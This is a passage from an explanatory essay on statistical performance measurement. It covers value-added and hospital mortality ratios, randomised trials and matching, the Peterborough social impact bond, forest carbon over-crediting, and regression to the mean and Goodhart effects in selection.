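Multi-year models also remove real changes along with random ones, so if a teacher improves a great deal this year, her score will show little of it. Officials who want to make annual decisions about pay or retraining need the information that these models remove, which is partly why school systems seldom use them. In the 2015–16 school year, 36 of the 46 American states that were introducing new evaluation systems included value-added or a comparable measure of pupils' progress. That count is a decade old, so it is a poor guide to practice in 2026. Brookings describes uses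 ranging from assigning teachers to classes to deciding pay and retention, and some systems were designed to publish individual teachers' scores.

### Expected deaths in hospitals

Hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, so a raw death rate is a poor measure of the quality of care. In 1999 the physician Brian Jarman and his colleagues developed a standardised mortality ratio for English hospitals, and several other countries adopted or adapted the method. The ratio is the actual number of deaths divided by the number a statistical model predicts, multiplied by 100. A hospital with 150 deaths and 120 expected deaths has a ratio of 125.

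*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) describes how the Dr Foster Unit, a research group at Imperial College London, calculated expected deaths. The unit used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, for 56 groups of diagnoses that accounted for 80% of hospital deaths. It estimated each patient's risk of dying based on age, sex, diagnosis, the deprivation of their neighbourhood, whether they arrived as an emergency, and other illnesses on their record. It then added up these risks to get the expected number of deaths for each hospital. A company, Dr Foster Intelligence, published the mortality ratios in the national press every year from 2001, and in 2007 promoted them as an effective way to compare hospitals' performance, safety and quality.

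Adjustment can change which hospitals appear to perform badly. *Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance* reports that, in Dutch data on hip fractures, nine hospitals had unusually high 30-day death rates before adjustment and eight did afterwards, but only three were in both groups. The other six in the first group would have had good reason to complain about a table of raw rates. Whether the five hospitals flagged only after adjustment belonged in the second group depends on how well the model predicted their patients' risks.

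That prediction depends on data the hospitals record themselves. Mohammed and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary hospitals that treat identical patients equally well. Each admits 7,000 people a year, spread evenly over seven levels of underlying illness, and each has 1,500 deaths. The first hospital records every patient's illnesses correctly, so the model predicts 1,500 deaths and the ratio is 100. The second often leaves illnesses out, so its patients look healthier on paper, the model predicts only 743 deaths, and the ratio is 202. The adjustment makes the comparison misleading, when comparing the raw numbers would have been fair.

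Hospitals can also use the same label for patients who are not equally ill. A hospital that admits people with minor injuries as emergencies will seem to have more high-risk patients than it does, because the model assumes that emergency patients are equally ill at every hospital. This raises the hospital's expected deaths and so lowers its ratio of actual to expected deaths. Mohammed and colleagues call this assumption of equal risk the "constant risk fallacy". Age and sex are safer to adjust for, because they don't change with the hospital.

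The researchers looked for both problems in four hospitals in the West Midlands with published ratios between 88 and 143. The hospital with the lowest ratio recorded the most underlying illness, but its patients' lengths of stay and raw death rate did not suggest they were sicker. As all four hospitals began to record more diagnoses per patient, the discrepancies in the measured effect of underlying illness shrank, as one would expect if coding had caused them. The share of emergency patients who arrived and left on the same day also varied from about 10% to 20%. These patients died at less than half the rate of other emergency patients, 46 per 1,000 compared with 107.

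Four hospitals are too few to show how large the bias was across England. The Dr Foster Unit disputed the criticism in *Monitoring mortality* (Aylin, Bottle and Jarman, 2009). Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* reproduces a graph from the unit's response and reports Jarman's view that the number of codes per patient has no significant effect. The graph's points are widely scattered, but their trend implies that a hospital recording 2.5 codes per patient would have a ratio 15 to 20 points higher than one recording 5.5 to 6. Coding may not explain all of that difference, since a badly run hospital might both keep poor records and give poor care.

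A national steering group formed in 2010 led to a new measure in England, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), which includes deaths up to 30 days after discharge. *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* acknowledges that differences in coding can change a hospital's expected deaths and therefore its mortality ratio.

Changes over time are hard to interpret too. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* (Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2013) calculated the SHMI for general acute trusts, the bodies that run English hospitals. Over the five years, admissions rose by 8%, deaths fell by 5%, and the national ratio fell by 24%, from 112 to 85. The raw death rate per admission fell by only about 12%. For the ratio to fall twice as much, the average patient's predicted risk must have risen by about 16%. Hospitals may have admitted older and sicker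 people, or recorded more of what was wrong with their patients, and the ratio would look the same in either case.

When a hospital's standardised mortality ratio changes, the hospital can at least check whether observed or expected deaths have changed. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) examines a trust in Shropshire whose ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year. Plotting observed and expected deaths separately showed that observed deaths had held steady, so the rise had to come from a fall of about a sixth in expected deaths. Managers who looked only at the ratio might have spent months looking for a decline in care.

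### How much an adjusted death rate can reveal

Even with perfect coding, quality of care does not explain everything left after adjustment. Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, call the assumption that it does the "case-mix adjustment fallacy". A model can adjust only for factors that people have identified and measured accurately, and preventable deaths are few and hard to detect among the many that no hospital could have prevented.

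Some of the same researchers later calculated how small that signal is. The best direct estimate available to them was that 6% of hospital deaths are preventable. In a large group of equally sized hospitals averaging 1,000 deaths a year each, that makes an average of 60 preventable deaths per hospital. The researchers assumed that preventable deaths vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 40% of their average, or 24 deaths, and total deaths with a standard deviation of 20%, or 200 deaths. They also assumed that risk adjustment explains 80% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in total deaths.

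The calculation then takes three lines.

- Variance left after adjustment: 20% of 200² = 8,000
- Variance due to preventable deaths: 24² = 576
- Largest share of the adjusted variation that preventable deaths can explain: 576 / 8,000 = 7.2%

This share is the ratio's reliability as a measure of preventable deaths, and a slightly different assumption about how death rates vary raises it only to about 8%. If a regulator investigated the 2.5% of hospitals with the highest ratios, at most 9% of them would be among the 2.5% with the highest rates of preventable death. The rest would be false alarms, and the regulator would miss at least 91% of the worst hospitals.

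These figures are estimates. The researchers inferred the 40% from a study of harmful events in care because nobody had directly measured how much preventable deaths vary between hospitals. The result is also very sensitive to the share of deaths that are preventable. If that share were 15% instead of 6%, the preventable part could explain up to 45% of the adjusted variation, and about 30% of the warnings could be correct. At 6%, preventable deaths would have to vary implausibly widely to reach the same accuracy. In a typical group of 20 hospitals, the worst would need more than 15 times the rate of the best.

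Estimating the preventable share is itself a matter of judgement, and two careful doctors can disagree about whether a death was avoidable. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) reviewed deaths at 34 English trusts and counted a death as avoidable if trained medical reviewers thought there was at least a 50% chance that it could have been avoided.

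The calculation helps to explain why researchers have struggled to connect adjusted death rates with other evidence of good care. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, a 2007 systematic review, found inconsistent results. It also found that a hospital's rate depended on how it was adjusted, though only six of the reviewed studies had tried more than one method.

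Defenders of the ratios often describe them as a screening tool for deciding which hospitals to examine more closely. That is better than treating them as a verdict, but a screen that is wrong ten times out of eleven still wastes investigators' time, damages the reputations of decent hospitals, and may falsely reassure those that pass. Reviewing patients' records directly avoids some of these problems but is more expensive.

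Statistical adjustment is more likely to work for outcomes that depend more on care. Deaths after planned surgery and deaths in childbirth are more often preventable than hospital deaths in general, so a difference in death rates between two maternity units is more likely to reflect what their staff did. In this respect, these outcomes are closer to the results of the six-week swimming course.

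## Using comparison groups and randomised trials

The council can compare the trainees with similar people who did not take the course, instead of predicting how the trainees would have fared without it. If both groups look for work in the same year, subtracting one placement rate from the other removes the warehouse's effect without anyone having to estimate its size. Company boards do the same when they compare a chief executive's results with those of rival firms. The hard part is finding a comparison group that is similar enough to the trainees.

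### Matching

For each trainee, the council could pick an adult from the employment office's records who did not take the course but had been out of work for about as long. Matching people on two or three characteristics is easy, but with thirty, hardly anyone has an exact counterpart. Researchers therefore often estimate the probability that someone with given characteristics would join the programme, called a propensity score, and pair each participant with one or more non-participants who have similar scores.

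If the council matches only on length of unemployment, 43% of the matched adults find work and the centre's contribution appears to be 17 percentage points. Regression adjustment gave the same answer because it used the same information. Matching relies less than regression on having the right formula, and it lets the council see when a trainee has no counterpart in the records.

But matching assumes that people with similar records would have done equally well without the programme. Suppose keen adults have a 55% chance of finding work without it and others have a 35% chance. Half of the trainees are keen, but only 40% of the people matched with them are.

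- Trainees without the course: 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 35 = 45%
- Matched adults: 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 35 = 43%

Nothing in the office's records would reveal this two-point error.

### Comparing changes over time

Evaluators can also compare a programme's results with its own earlier results. Suppose the centre had started coaching trainees for interviews in the warehouse year, when its placement rate rose from 60% to 68%. A before-and-after comparison would put the effect of the coaching at eight percentage points, which would be right only if nothing else affecting placements had changed.

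Economists often deal with this problem by using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a centre in the next town offered no coaching, and its placement rate rose from 50% to 57% when the warehouse opened. The estimated effect of the coaching is then

(68 − 60) − (57 − 50) = 1 point

The second centre can have weaker teachers or less employable trainees, because any constant difference between the centres cancels out. But the method requires parallel trends, meaning that without the coaching both placement rates would have changed by the same number of points. If the bus to the warehouse stops only in the first town, that town's centre would have improved more anyway, and the estimated effect of the coaching will include the effect of the bus. Researchers usually check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years. If they did, parallel trends are more plausible, but the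 effect of a new bus service would not show up in the earlier data.

The timing of enrolment can also distort the result. People often sign up for training soon after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low, and many would recover without help. If the comparison group consists of people in steady work, their earnings show no such recovery, so the estimated effect of the course includes gains the trainees would have made anyway.

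### Drawing lots

Now suppose 400 people apply for the centre's 200 places and staff draw lots. A keen applicant is as likely to lose as to win, so on average half of the winners and half of the losers are keen. The same reasoning applies to health, family connections and anything else nobody thought to record. If the lottery were repeated many times, the losers' placement rate would therefore average 45%, which is the figure the council needs.

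*Active and Passive Causal Inference Learning* (2023) gives a general derivation. Let *a* stand for taking the course or not taking it, and *x* for a background characteristic such as keenness. The council wants to know what would happen if every applicant got *a*:

Σ P(work | *a*, *x*) × P(*x*)

It sees only what happens to the applicants who actually got *a*:

Σ P(work | *a*, *x*) × P(*x* | *a*)

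The two sums differ when keen people are more common in one group than the other. A lottery makes *a* independent of *x*, so P(*x* | *a*) = P(*x*) and the sums are equal. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) states the condition using potential outcomes. If assignment is independent of *Y*(0) and *Y*(1), and one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, the difference between the groups' averages is an unbiased estimate of the average effect.

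An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in any particular lottery. With 200 people in each group, the shares of keen applicants would typically differ by about five percentage points, which would shift the result by about one point. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 2018 that randomisation does not make the groups equal in a single randomised controlled trial (RCT). *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* quotes their conclusion that "any special status for RCTs is unwarranted". It also describes the more common view among economists and statisticians, that experiments are the most credible basis for causal claims.

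Deaton and Cartwright's conclusion seems too strong. Chance differences between the groups are noise, which the trial's margin of error takes into account, while the hidden keenness in a matched comparison is bias. This difference is a good reason to give trials special status when the council asks what the course did for these applicants. But it doesn't make a trial of 50 people better than a careful matched study of 50,000, or show that the trial's result would hold in another town.

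### How many people a trial needs

Researchers commonly plan a trial to have 80% power and 5% significance. This means that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a chosen size, and that a programme with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / *d*²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the placement rates with and without the course, and *d* is the difference between them. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a course with a placement rate of 60%, the formula gives these results.

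| Effect to detect | People in each group | Years needed at 200 trainees a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 170 | 1 |
| 10 points | 380 | 2 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 8 |
| 1 point | 38,000 | 190 |

The formula for a trial's sample size divides by the square of the effect, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. No trial of finite size would bring the margin of error to zero.

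With 200 winners and 200 losers, the centre could show within a year that a 15-point effect was probably real. But the 95% margin would be about 10 points either way, and the council needs to know whether the contribution exceeds 10 points, the level at which the centre pays for itself. Distinguishing 15 from 10 again means detecting a five-point difference, which takes about 1,500 people in each group. Collecting that much data would take eight years, and the centre might no longer teach the same course by then.

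No-shows further increase the number of people a trial needs. If only 60% of those offered a place attend, a course that raises attendees' placement rate by 15 percentage points raises the whole group's rate by only 9. Dividing 9 by 0.6 recovers the 15, provided that the offer itself has no effect on people who don't attend. But detecting a 9-point difference takes nearly three times as many people as detecting a 15-point one.

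### Other places and other people

The course may help more when a warehouse is hiring, so a trial in that year may be a poor guide to the next, when the large employer cuts a shift. Randomisation ensures a fair comparison between the applicants who won a place and those who didn't. It doesn't make those applicants resemble people elsewhere, so the council needs separate evidence to apply the result to another town.

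Trainees can also affect the comparison group by taking jobs its members would otherwise have got. Suppose they take ten, so 80 of the 200 losing applicants find work instead of 90. The employment rate is then 60% for trainees and 40% for losing applicants, which gives an estimated effect of 20 points, or 40 jobs. But the trainees gained 30 jobs and the losing applicants lost ten, so the town gained only 20. The estimate is twice the town's gain, and it would still be twice the gain in a larger trial with the same rate of displacement.

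Spillovers can also make a trial understate the effect, because trainees may pass on what they learned to friends who lost the lottery, and then both groups improve. Researchers can reduce these problems by randomly choosing whole towns instead of individuals, so that most spillovers stay within one group. But people in the same town share an economy, so 1,000 trainees in two towns provide much less information than 1,000 trainees in 100 towns.

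### Testing job centres' scores against an experiment

American job training is a rare case where ordinary performance scores can be compared with experimental results. Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), a federal programme of the 1980s and 1990s, more than 600 training centres worked to performance standards. The scores included trainees' employment and hourly wages when they left, and their employment and weekly earnings 13 weeks later. In a national study, 16 of the centres randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could use the programme or to a control group that could not for 18 months.

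Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, used this experiment to check the scores. Since a trial cannot be used to measure the effect on each person, they sorted adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education, recent work and training centre. They calculated each subgroup's average score and the programme's average effect on its members' earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. About 40% of the people offered the programme had not taken part, so they divided each effect by the share who enrolled. If the scores reflected the programme's contribution, the subgroups with the highest scores should have gained the most.

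For women, 15 of the 16 relationships between scores and effects were negative, although most could have been due to chance. When a subgroup's average wage on leaving was a dollar an hour higher, its estimated gain in earnings over 18 months was $578 lower, with a standard error of $304. The employment scores did somewhat better for men, with a few positive relationships that were close to statistically significant. No score explained more than about an eighth of the variation in effects.

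Women on welfare tended to do worse after the programme than other women, but they appear to have gained more from it. Over 30 months, it raised their earnings by an estimated $3,600 or so and lowered other women's by an estimated $900 or so. A centre that wanted high scores would therefore have had a reason to turn away the women it helped most. However, these estimates are rough, and across all the characteristics, the economists found little evidence that choosing the most employable applicants changed the programme's effectiveness much.

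They also estimated the gains by assuming that the programme would not change how people ranked by earnings. On that assumption, women between the 20th and 90th percentiles gained about the same amount, roughly $800 over 18 months. If that is right, a centre whose trainees earn more has not necessarily done more for them.

The relationships might look stronger in a larger experiment, because most of the subgroup effects were estimated imprecisely and even a perfect score could not predict the chance errors in those estimates. But such errors would not normally turn a strong positive relationship into a negative one. Of six other studies that Heckman and colleagues reviewed, four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results. The most favourable study was of a programme that trained home health aides, in which similar people all received much the same training. The scores may work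 better in such cases because there are fewer differences between trainees that could be mistaken for the effect of the course.

The experiment's results also may not apply to the whole programme. Its organisers had wanted to choose centres at random, but so many refused that they had to rely on volunteers. The 16 centres that took part were similar to the others on average, and Heckman and colleagues call their findings suggestive for the programme. Even so, according to Heckman and Smith (2000), in *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates*, the results for young people led to large budget cuts. The experiment had found that the programme lowered young men's earnings over 18 months.

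### The Peterborough prison bond

In 2010 the British government agreed to pay for a prison programme according to its estimated effect on reconvictions. The programme, the One Service, helped men leaving Peterborough prison after sentences of less than 12 months. Seventeen charitable foundations committed £5 million to it through the world's first social impact bond. They would get their money back, with a return, if reconvictions fell by at least 7.5% across the whole pilot, or earlier if they fell by 10% in one group of about 1,000 men.

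The Ministry of Justice chose to compare the Peterborough men with matched men leaving other prisons during the same period, because a simple before-and-after comparison would have rewarded or punished investors for changes in sentencing policy or the economy. Taking part in the programme was voluntary, but the Barrow Cadbury Trust notes that the results covered every man in the Peterborough group. Counting only those who took part would have meant comparing men who had accepted help with men who had never been offered any.

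The first group had 142 reconvictions per 100 men, compared with 155 in the matched group, according to Civil Society's *Peterborough social impact bond reduces reoffending but makes no payout yet*. This was a reduction of 8.4%, too small for early payment. A second team of researchers tried to reproduce the figure and got 2.6%. The two figures did not differ significantly in statistical terms, but the first was above 7.5% and the second well below it.

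The second team also noticed a problem with how the first had formed the groups. A man who left another prison in March, was reconvicted, and left Peterborough in October counted as a Peterborough man. This rule moved some known reoffenders into the Peterborough group. That group was much smaller than the comparison group, so each of these men had more effect on its average. For the second group of prisoners, the team assigned each man according to his first release in the period.

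Dorsett (2017), in *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, tested how much this choice mattered by applying both rules to both groups of prisoners.

| | Reduction under the original rule | Reduction under the revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| Second group | 6.7% | 12.7% |

These are not the figures that determined payment, because Dorsett left out four comparison prisons to keep the analysis consistent. The two results for the second group don't differ significantly from each other. But he points out that differences of this size could have important financial implications when the payment threshold is fixed.

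The matching worked well on the characteristics it used. Under the original rule, men in the first group had an average of 32.3 previous offences and their matches had 32.2, and both groups averaged 33.5 years old. However, these characteristics were mostly demographic details and criminal records, and did not include whether a man had a home or a job to go to, or how active the police were in his area, all of which could affect whether he was reconvicted.

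Civil Society's *Peterborough social impact bond investors repaid in full* (2017) reported that the official final result was a 9% reduction in reconvictions, and that investors got their money back with a return of 3% a year. Dorsett's estimates imply a margin of error of about 10 points either way for each group of prisoners. If the official estimates were about as precise and their errors were independent, the margin for both groups together would be about seven points. The programme probably reduced reconvictions, but it is much less certain that the true reduction exceeded 7.5%.

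The bond ended early because the government introduced mandatory supervision for all prisoners with short sentences. Webster (2017) notes that this made it impossible to judge the bond against a control group. Similar men leaving other prisons would now get support too, so their reconvictions would no longer show what happened without support.

### Credits for forests that would have been cut down

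Forest carbon credits depend even more heavily on a counterfactual, because they represent deforestation that did not happen. Under a scheme called REDD+, projects protect tropical forests and sell credits to companies that want to offset their emissions. A project's credits depend on how far actual deforestation falls below its baseline, which is the amount predicted without the project.

Suppose a baseline predicts that a forest will lose 1,000 hectares, and satellites show that it lost 400. The project gets credit for saving 600 hectares. If the forest would have lost only 460 hectares without the project, the project saved 60. The baseline was a little more than twice the correct figure, but the project received ten times as many credits as it should have.

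The certifier Verra let developers of the first generation of projects choose reference areas and predict the baseline from past deforestation there. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) brought together six independent evaluations of 44 such projects. The evaluations compared each project with similar unprotected forest and measured deforestation in both after the fact. On average across the evaluations, 36 of the 44 projects had reduced deforestation, but together they had claimed 10.7 times as much as the evaluations supported (95% interval 5.4 to 26.5). A few very large projects caused much of the excess, and without the nine largest the ratio was about 4.

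The reference areas help to explain the excess. One project in Peru used neighbouring land where the average travel time to healthcare, a rough measure of remoteness, was 14 hours. The average in the project itself was more than 25 hours, so loggers and farmers would have found its forest harder to reach. The same pattern appeared across the 17 projects with mapped reference areas. Swinfield and colleagues attribute much of the remaining excess to the models that predicted future deforestation, although they stress that the split between the two causes is uncertain. Developers could choose between approved methods, and both they and the certification bodies had a financial interest in issuing more credits.

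*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. It evaluated 52 projects using synthetic controls, which are weighted combinations of unprotected areas. According to iDiv, a German research centre where one of the researchers works, about a third of the project units had significantly less deforestation than their controls, and 17% had more. Only about 13% of tradable credits appeared to represent real reductions. Swinfield's team included the Tang estimates among its six evaluations, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

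Verra had already rejected earlier studies of this kind in 2023, arguing that they ignored local causes of deforestation and that developers deliberately choose forests under acute threat. If so, the comparison forests were safer than the project forests would have been without the projects, and the studies underestimated what the projects saved. Verra also pointed to disagreements between the studies. In one of its examples, relayed by ClimatePartner, a company that sells climate services, two of the studies covered the same 12 Brazilian projects. One found lower deforestation in 33% of them and the other in 92%.

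The objection about local threats is the same as the one about keen trainees, and matching on more recorded characteristics cannot rule it out. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, published in 2026, instead examined how strong an unrecorded threat would have to be to justify the credits, using a forest's accessibility, one of the strongest known causes of deforestation, as a benchmark. The University of Oxford's *Unobserved confounders cannot explain the discrepancy between claimed and actual carbon offsets* reports that for many projects the unrecorded threat would have to be implausibly strong. Some projects, however, deserved more credits than they got.

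Such a test cannot rule out a hidden threat, but it makes the credits as a whole hard to defend. Another industry objection was that the global satellite maps used in independent studies miss deforestation that the projects' own maps detect. Swinfield and colleagues checked this in 36 project areas and found that the global map showed more loss, with a median of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17% in the projects' own figures.

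Verra has since conceded that at least one project issued too many credits. In September 2025, after an investigation, it cancelled more than 15 million credits from a project in Zimbabwe, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra concludes investigation into REDD project, finds 15 mln ‘hot air’ credits* (2025). It has also replaced the old rules with a method that uses independent data providers to set baselines for whole jurisdictions, such as a state or province. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) reports that the first credits under this method were close to being issued in April 2026.

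Developers can no longer pick a convenient reference area, but the new baselines are still forecasts from past deforestation. Swinfield and colleagues cite evidence that deforestation in jurisdictions without projects has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. Verra replies that its critics assume perfect foresight, that it updates baselines every four to six years, and that over-crediting in one area cancels under-crediting in another. The errors would tend to cancel if jurisdictions joined at random, but not if they tended to join when they expected deforestation to fall anyway.

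Because nobody has perfect foresight, there is reason to wait and measure what happens in comparable forests. Swinfield's team recommends issuing credits only on the basis of such measurements. Developers would then have to raise money for a project without knowing how many credits it would earn.

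## What happens when the highest scores are selected

A regional government that funds 100 training centres can rank them by placement rate and expand the top one. Even if outside factors favour no centre in the long run, the centre that ranks first this year has probably had a lucky year. How much of its lead is due to luck depends on how much the centres' true contributions vary compared with everything else that affects their scores.

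### Regression to the mean

Suppose that contributions vary between centres with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and external factors with a standard deviation of 10, and that recording error is negligible. If contributions and external factors are unrelated, their variances add up:

Var(*S*) = Var(*C*) + Var(*E*) = 5² + 10² = 125

The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences in contribution. Here it is 25/125, or 0.2.

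Now take a centre whose placement rate is 20 points above average. Its contribution could be 10 points above average and its luck another 10, but so high a contribution is rare. More likely, the centre is slightly better than average and its town had a very good year. If contributions and external factors both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the average contribution of centres with a given score is

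average contribution + reliability × (score − average score)

For this centre that is 0.2 × 20, or 4 points above average, and external factors account for the other 16. If next year's external factors are unrelated to this year's, the centre's lead will shrink on average from 20 points to 4, even if its teachers and course stay the same. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also happens at the bottom of the list. A centre 20 points below average will recover 16 points on average the next year, and inspectors who visited in between may think they caused the recovery.

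The 4 points are an average. Contributions among centres with this score have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so roughly one in five of these centres contributes less than the average for all centres.

Averaging several years' scores makes them more reliable. With *n* years, the variance from external factors falls to 100/*n*, so

reliability = 25 / (25 + 100/*n*)

Four years give a reliability of 0.5, and it takes 16 years to reach 0.8. Few centres teach the same course for that long. The formula also assumes that each centre's contribution stays constant throughout and that each year's external factors are independent of the last year's. The government learns less from a three-year recession than from three separate bad years.

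A third assumption is that no town is permanently easier to work in. Suppose half of the external variance comes from lasting differences between towns. Scores from any two years would then have a correlation of 75/125, or 0.6, so the ranking would look fairly stable. But averaging the scores over any number of years would give a reliability of at most 25/75, or a third, as a measure of contribution. A government that trusts its ranking because it changes little from year to year will therefore credit some centres for the wealth of their towns.

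### Small schools at both ends of the table

In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (2002), the economists Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger, who later ran the classroom experiment in Los Angeles, found this pattern in American school results. The median elementary school had only 69 pupils in a grade, and the 95% interval for such a school's average score ran from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of schools its size.

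From 1997, North Carolina gave a banner and a banquet to the 25 schools whose pupils had gained most since the previous year. Over four years, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, compared with 1.2% of the largest tenth. The state also sent assistance teams to schools with very poor results, and all but one of the elementary schools that received a team were among the smallest 40%. Average gains did not differ significantly by size, so the awards do not show that small schools teach better. But the variance of the gains was more than four times as large among the smallest schools as among the largest.

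Small schools might really differ more than large ones. To estimate how much of the variation was temporary, Kane and Staiger checked whether schools that improved one year tended to fall back the next. If scores were pure noise, a lucky year would produce a rise and then a fall, so successive changes would have a correlation of −0.5. If every change were permanent, the correlation would be zero. For fourth-grade maths in North Carolina it was −0.37, which implies that about 74% of the variance in annual changes was temporary.

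Newspapers and legislators can easily read too much into such changes. In 1999 the Boston Globe published a long article on how Provincetown had changed its teaching after the town's scores improved more than any other's in Massachusetts, though only 22 pupils had taken the test. Early versions of the No Child Left Behind Act, passed by both houses of Congress in 2001, required schools to improve in maths and reading every year. The share of North Carolina pupils proficient in maths had risen from 55% to 70% in five years, but fewer than 2% of the state's schools had improved in both subjects every year. Congress rewrote the rule after an analysis suggested that almost every school in the country would fail it at least once in five years.

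Kane and Staiger's figures also show that adjusting for external factors can make a measure noisier. Average test scores were fairly stable, with temporary factors accounting for 27% of the variance among the smallest fifth of schools. Some of that stability probably came from the families the schools served. Pupils' gains over the year are a fairer measure, but temporary factors accounted for 56% of their variance. Subtracting pupils' earlier scores removes much of the lasting difference between schools and leaves at least as much noise.

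Noise helps small schools when the threshold is so high that only a lucky school can reach it, and hurts them when most schools would reach it in an ordinary year. To win an award in California, a school had to improve as a whole and in each sizeable ethnic or disadvantaged group. Kane and Staiger compare this to flipping a coin for every group and giving the award only if every coin lands heads. Among small schools, those with the most groups were roughly half as likely to win as those with one group, although their scores had grown slightly more.

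### Shrinkage

The regression formula can also correct the scores before anyone uses them. This correction, called shrinkage, moves every score towards the average, and moves unreliable scores furthest.

Shrinkage leaves the centres' order unchanged if all their scores are equally reliable, but it can reverse the order if they aren't. Suppose one centre was 20 points above average in its only year, while another has been 12 points above average over four years. The first score has a reliability of 0.2 and shrinks to 4 points above average. The second has a reliability of 0.5 and shrinks to 6 points, so the government should prefer the second centre.

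Nobody knows the reliabilities in advance, but researchers can estimate them from the records of many schools, a method called empirical Bayes. Kane and Staiger (2001), in *Improving School Accountability Measures*, found that estimates made this way predicted schools' later performance much better than a single year's average. In their 2002 article, the best weighting of past scores more than doubled the share of variation in later scores they could forecast. A simple average of several years usually achieved more than half of that improvement, so a government without statisticians can still get much of the benefit.

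Shrinkage reduces the typical error across all centres, but it underrates a new centre that really is excellent. Its first-year score will shrink as much as a lucky centre's, so it may wait years for recognition.

### The optimizer's curse

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same effect in business decisions and called it the optimizer's curse. If a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, that project will on average be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

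*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also works for training centres. Let A be the centre with the highest estimate and B the centre that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. A's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because which centre is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so A's error must average zero or more.

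Smith and Winkler calculated how much the highest estimate overstates the chosen option's true value when all options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the overstatement is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. Considering more options therefore tends to raise the highest estimate even when the added options are no better.

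Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the best option is then selected more often. If three options are one standard deviation apart, the best one is selected 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The 2006 paper reported 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, attributed to an error in their simulation. Real differences therefore reduce the disappointment less than they had first reported.

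External factors distort a ranking only when they affect the centres differently. If all the centres are in one region and a recession lowers every placement rate by 10 points, their order stays the same.

If the regional government selects the centre with the highest placement rate out of ten, that rate will on average be about 17 points above the mean, but the centre's own contribution will be only about 3.4 points above average. Choosing the best of the ten with exact knowledge of every contribution would gain 7.7 points on average, while choosing at random would gain nothing. Selecting on a score with a reliability of 0.2 therefore achieves 45% of the possible gain.

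Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior (a probability distribution for the true values before seeing the estimates) and update it using Bayes' rule. When the distributions are normal, this is shrinkage. If the prior is right, someone who chooses the option with the highest updated value will not be disappointed on average. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from. Years of records can provide them for 100 centres, but a company choosing between three unprecedented projects has to rely mostly on judgement.

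### Goodhart's law without gaming

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high metric selects partly for the goal and partly for the gap between the metric and the goal. In their other forms of the law, the metric moves outside the range where people had observed its link with the goal, the regulator's own action breaks the link, or someone else exploits it. Regressional Goodhart can occur without any of these. Even if the staff of all 100 centres were honest and unaware of the ranking, the winner's score would still overstate its contribution.

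Manheim and Garrabrant correctly say that this form is unavoidable with any inexact metric, but the effect can be tiny. If the reliability is 0.99, the winner loses on average only 1% of its lead.

They also define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and metric. "Collapse" is too strong a word for their simplest model, in which the metric is the goal plus normally distributed noise. For centres with a reliability of 0.2, the model gives these figures.

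| Centres selected | Average lead in score, in points | Average lead in contribution, in points | Correlation between score and contribution among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Top half | 8.9 | 1.8 | 0.29 |
| Top 10% | 19.6 | 3.9 | 0.20 |
| Top 1% | 29.8 | 6.0 | 0.15 |

The correlation weakens because the selected centres have similar scores, and luck accounts for most of the remaining differences. But stricter selection still finds better centres.

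### When stricter selection stops helping

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out what happens when they are more common. Their metric is *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is an error. The error is independent of the goal in all but one of their theorems. They select only the highest values of *M*, and make the selected share ever smaller.

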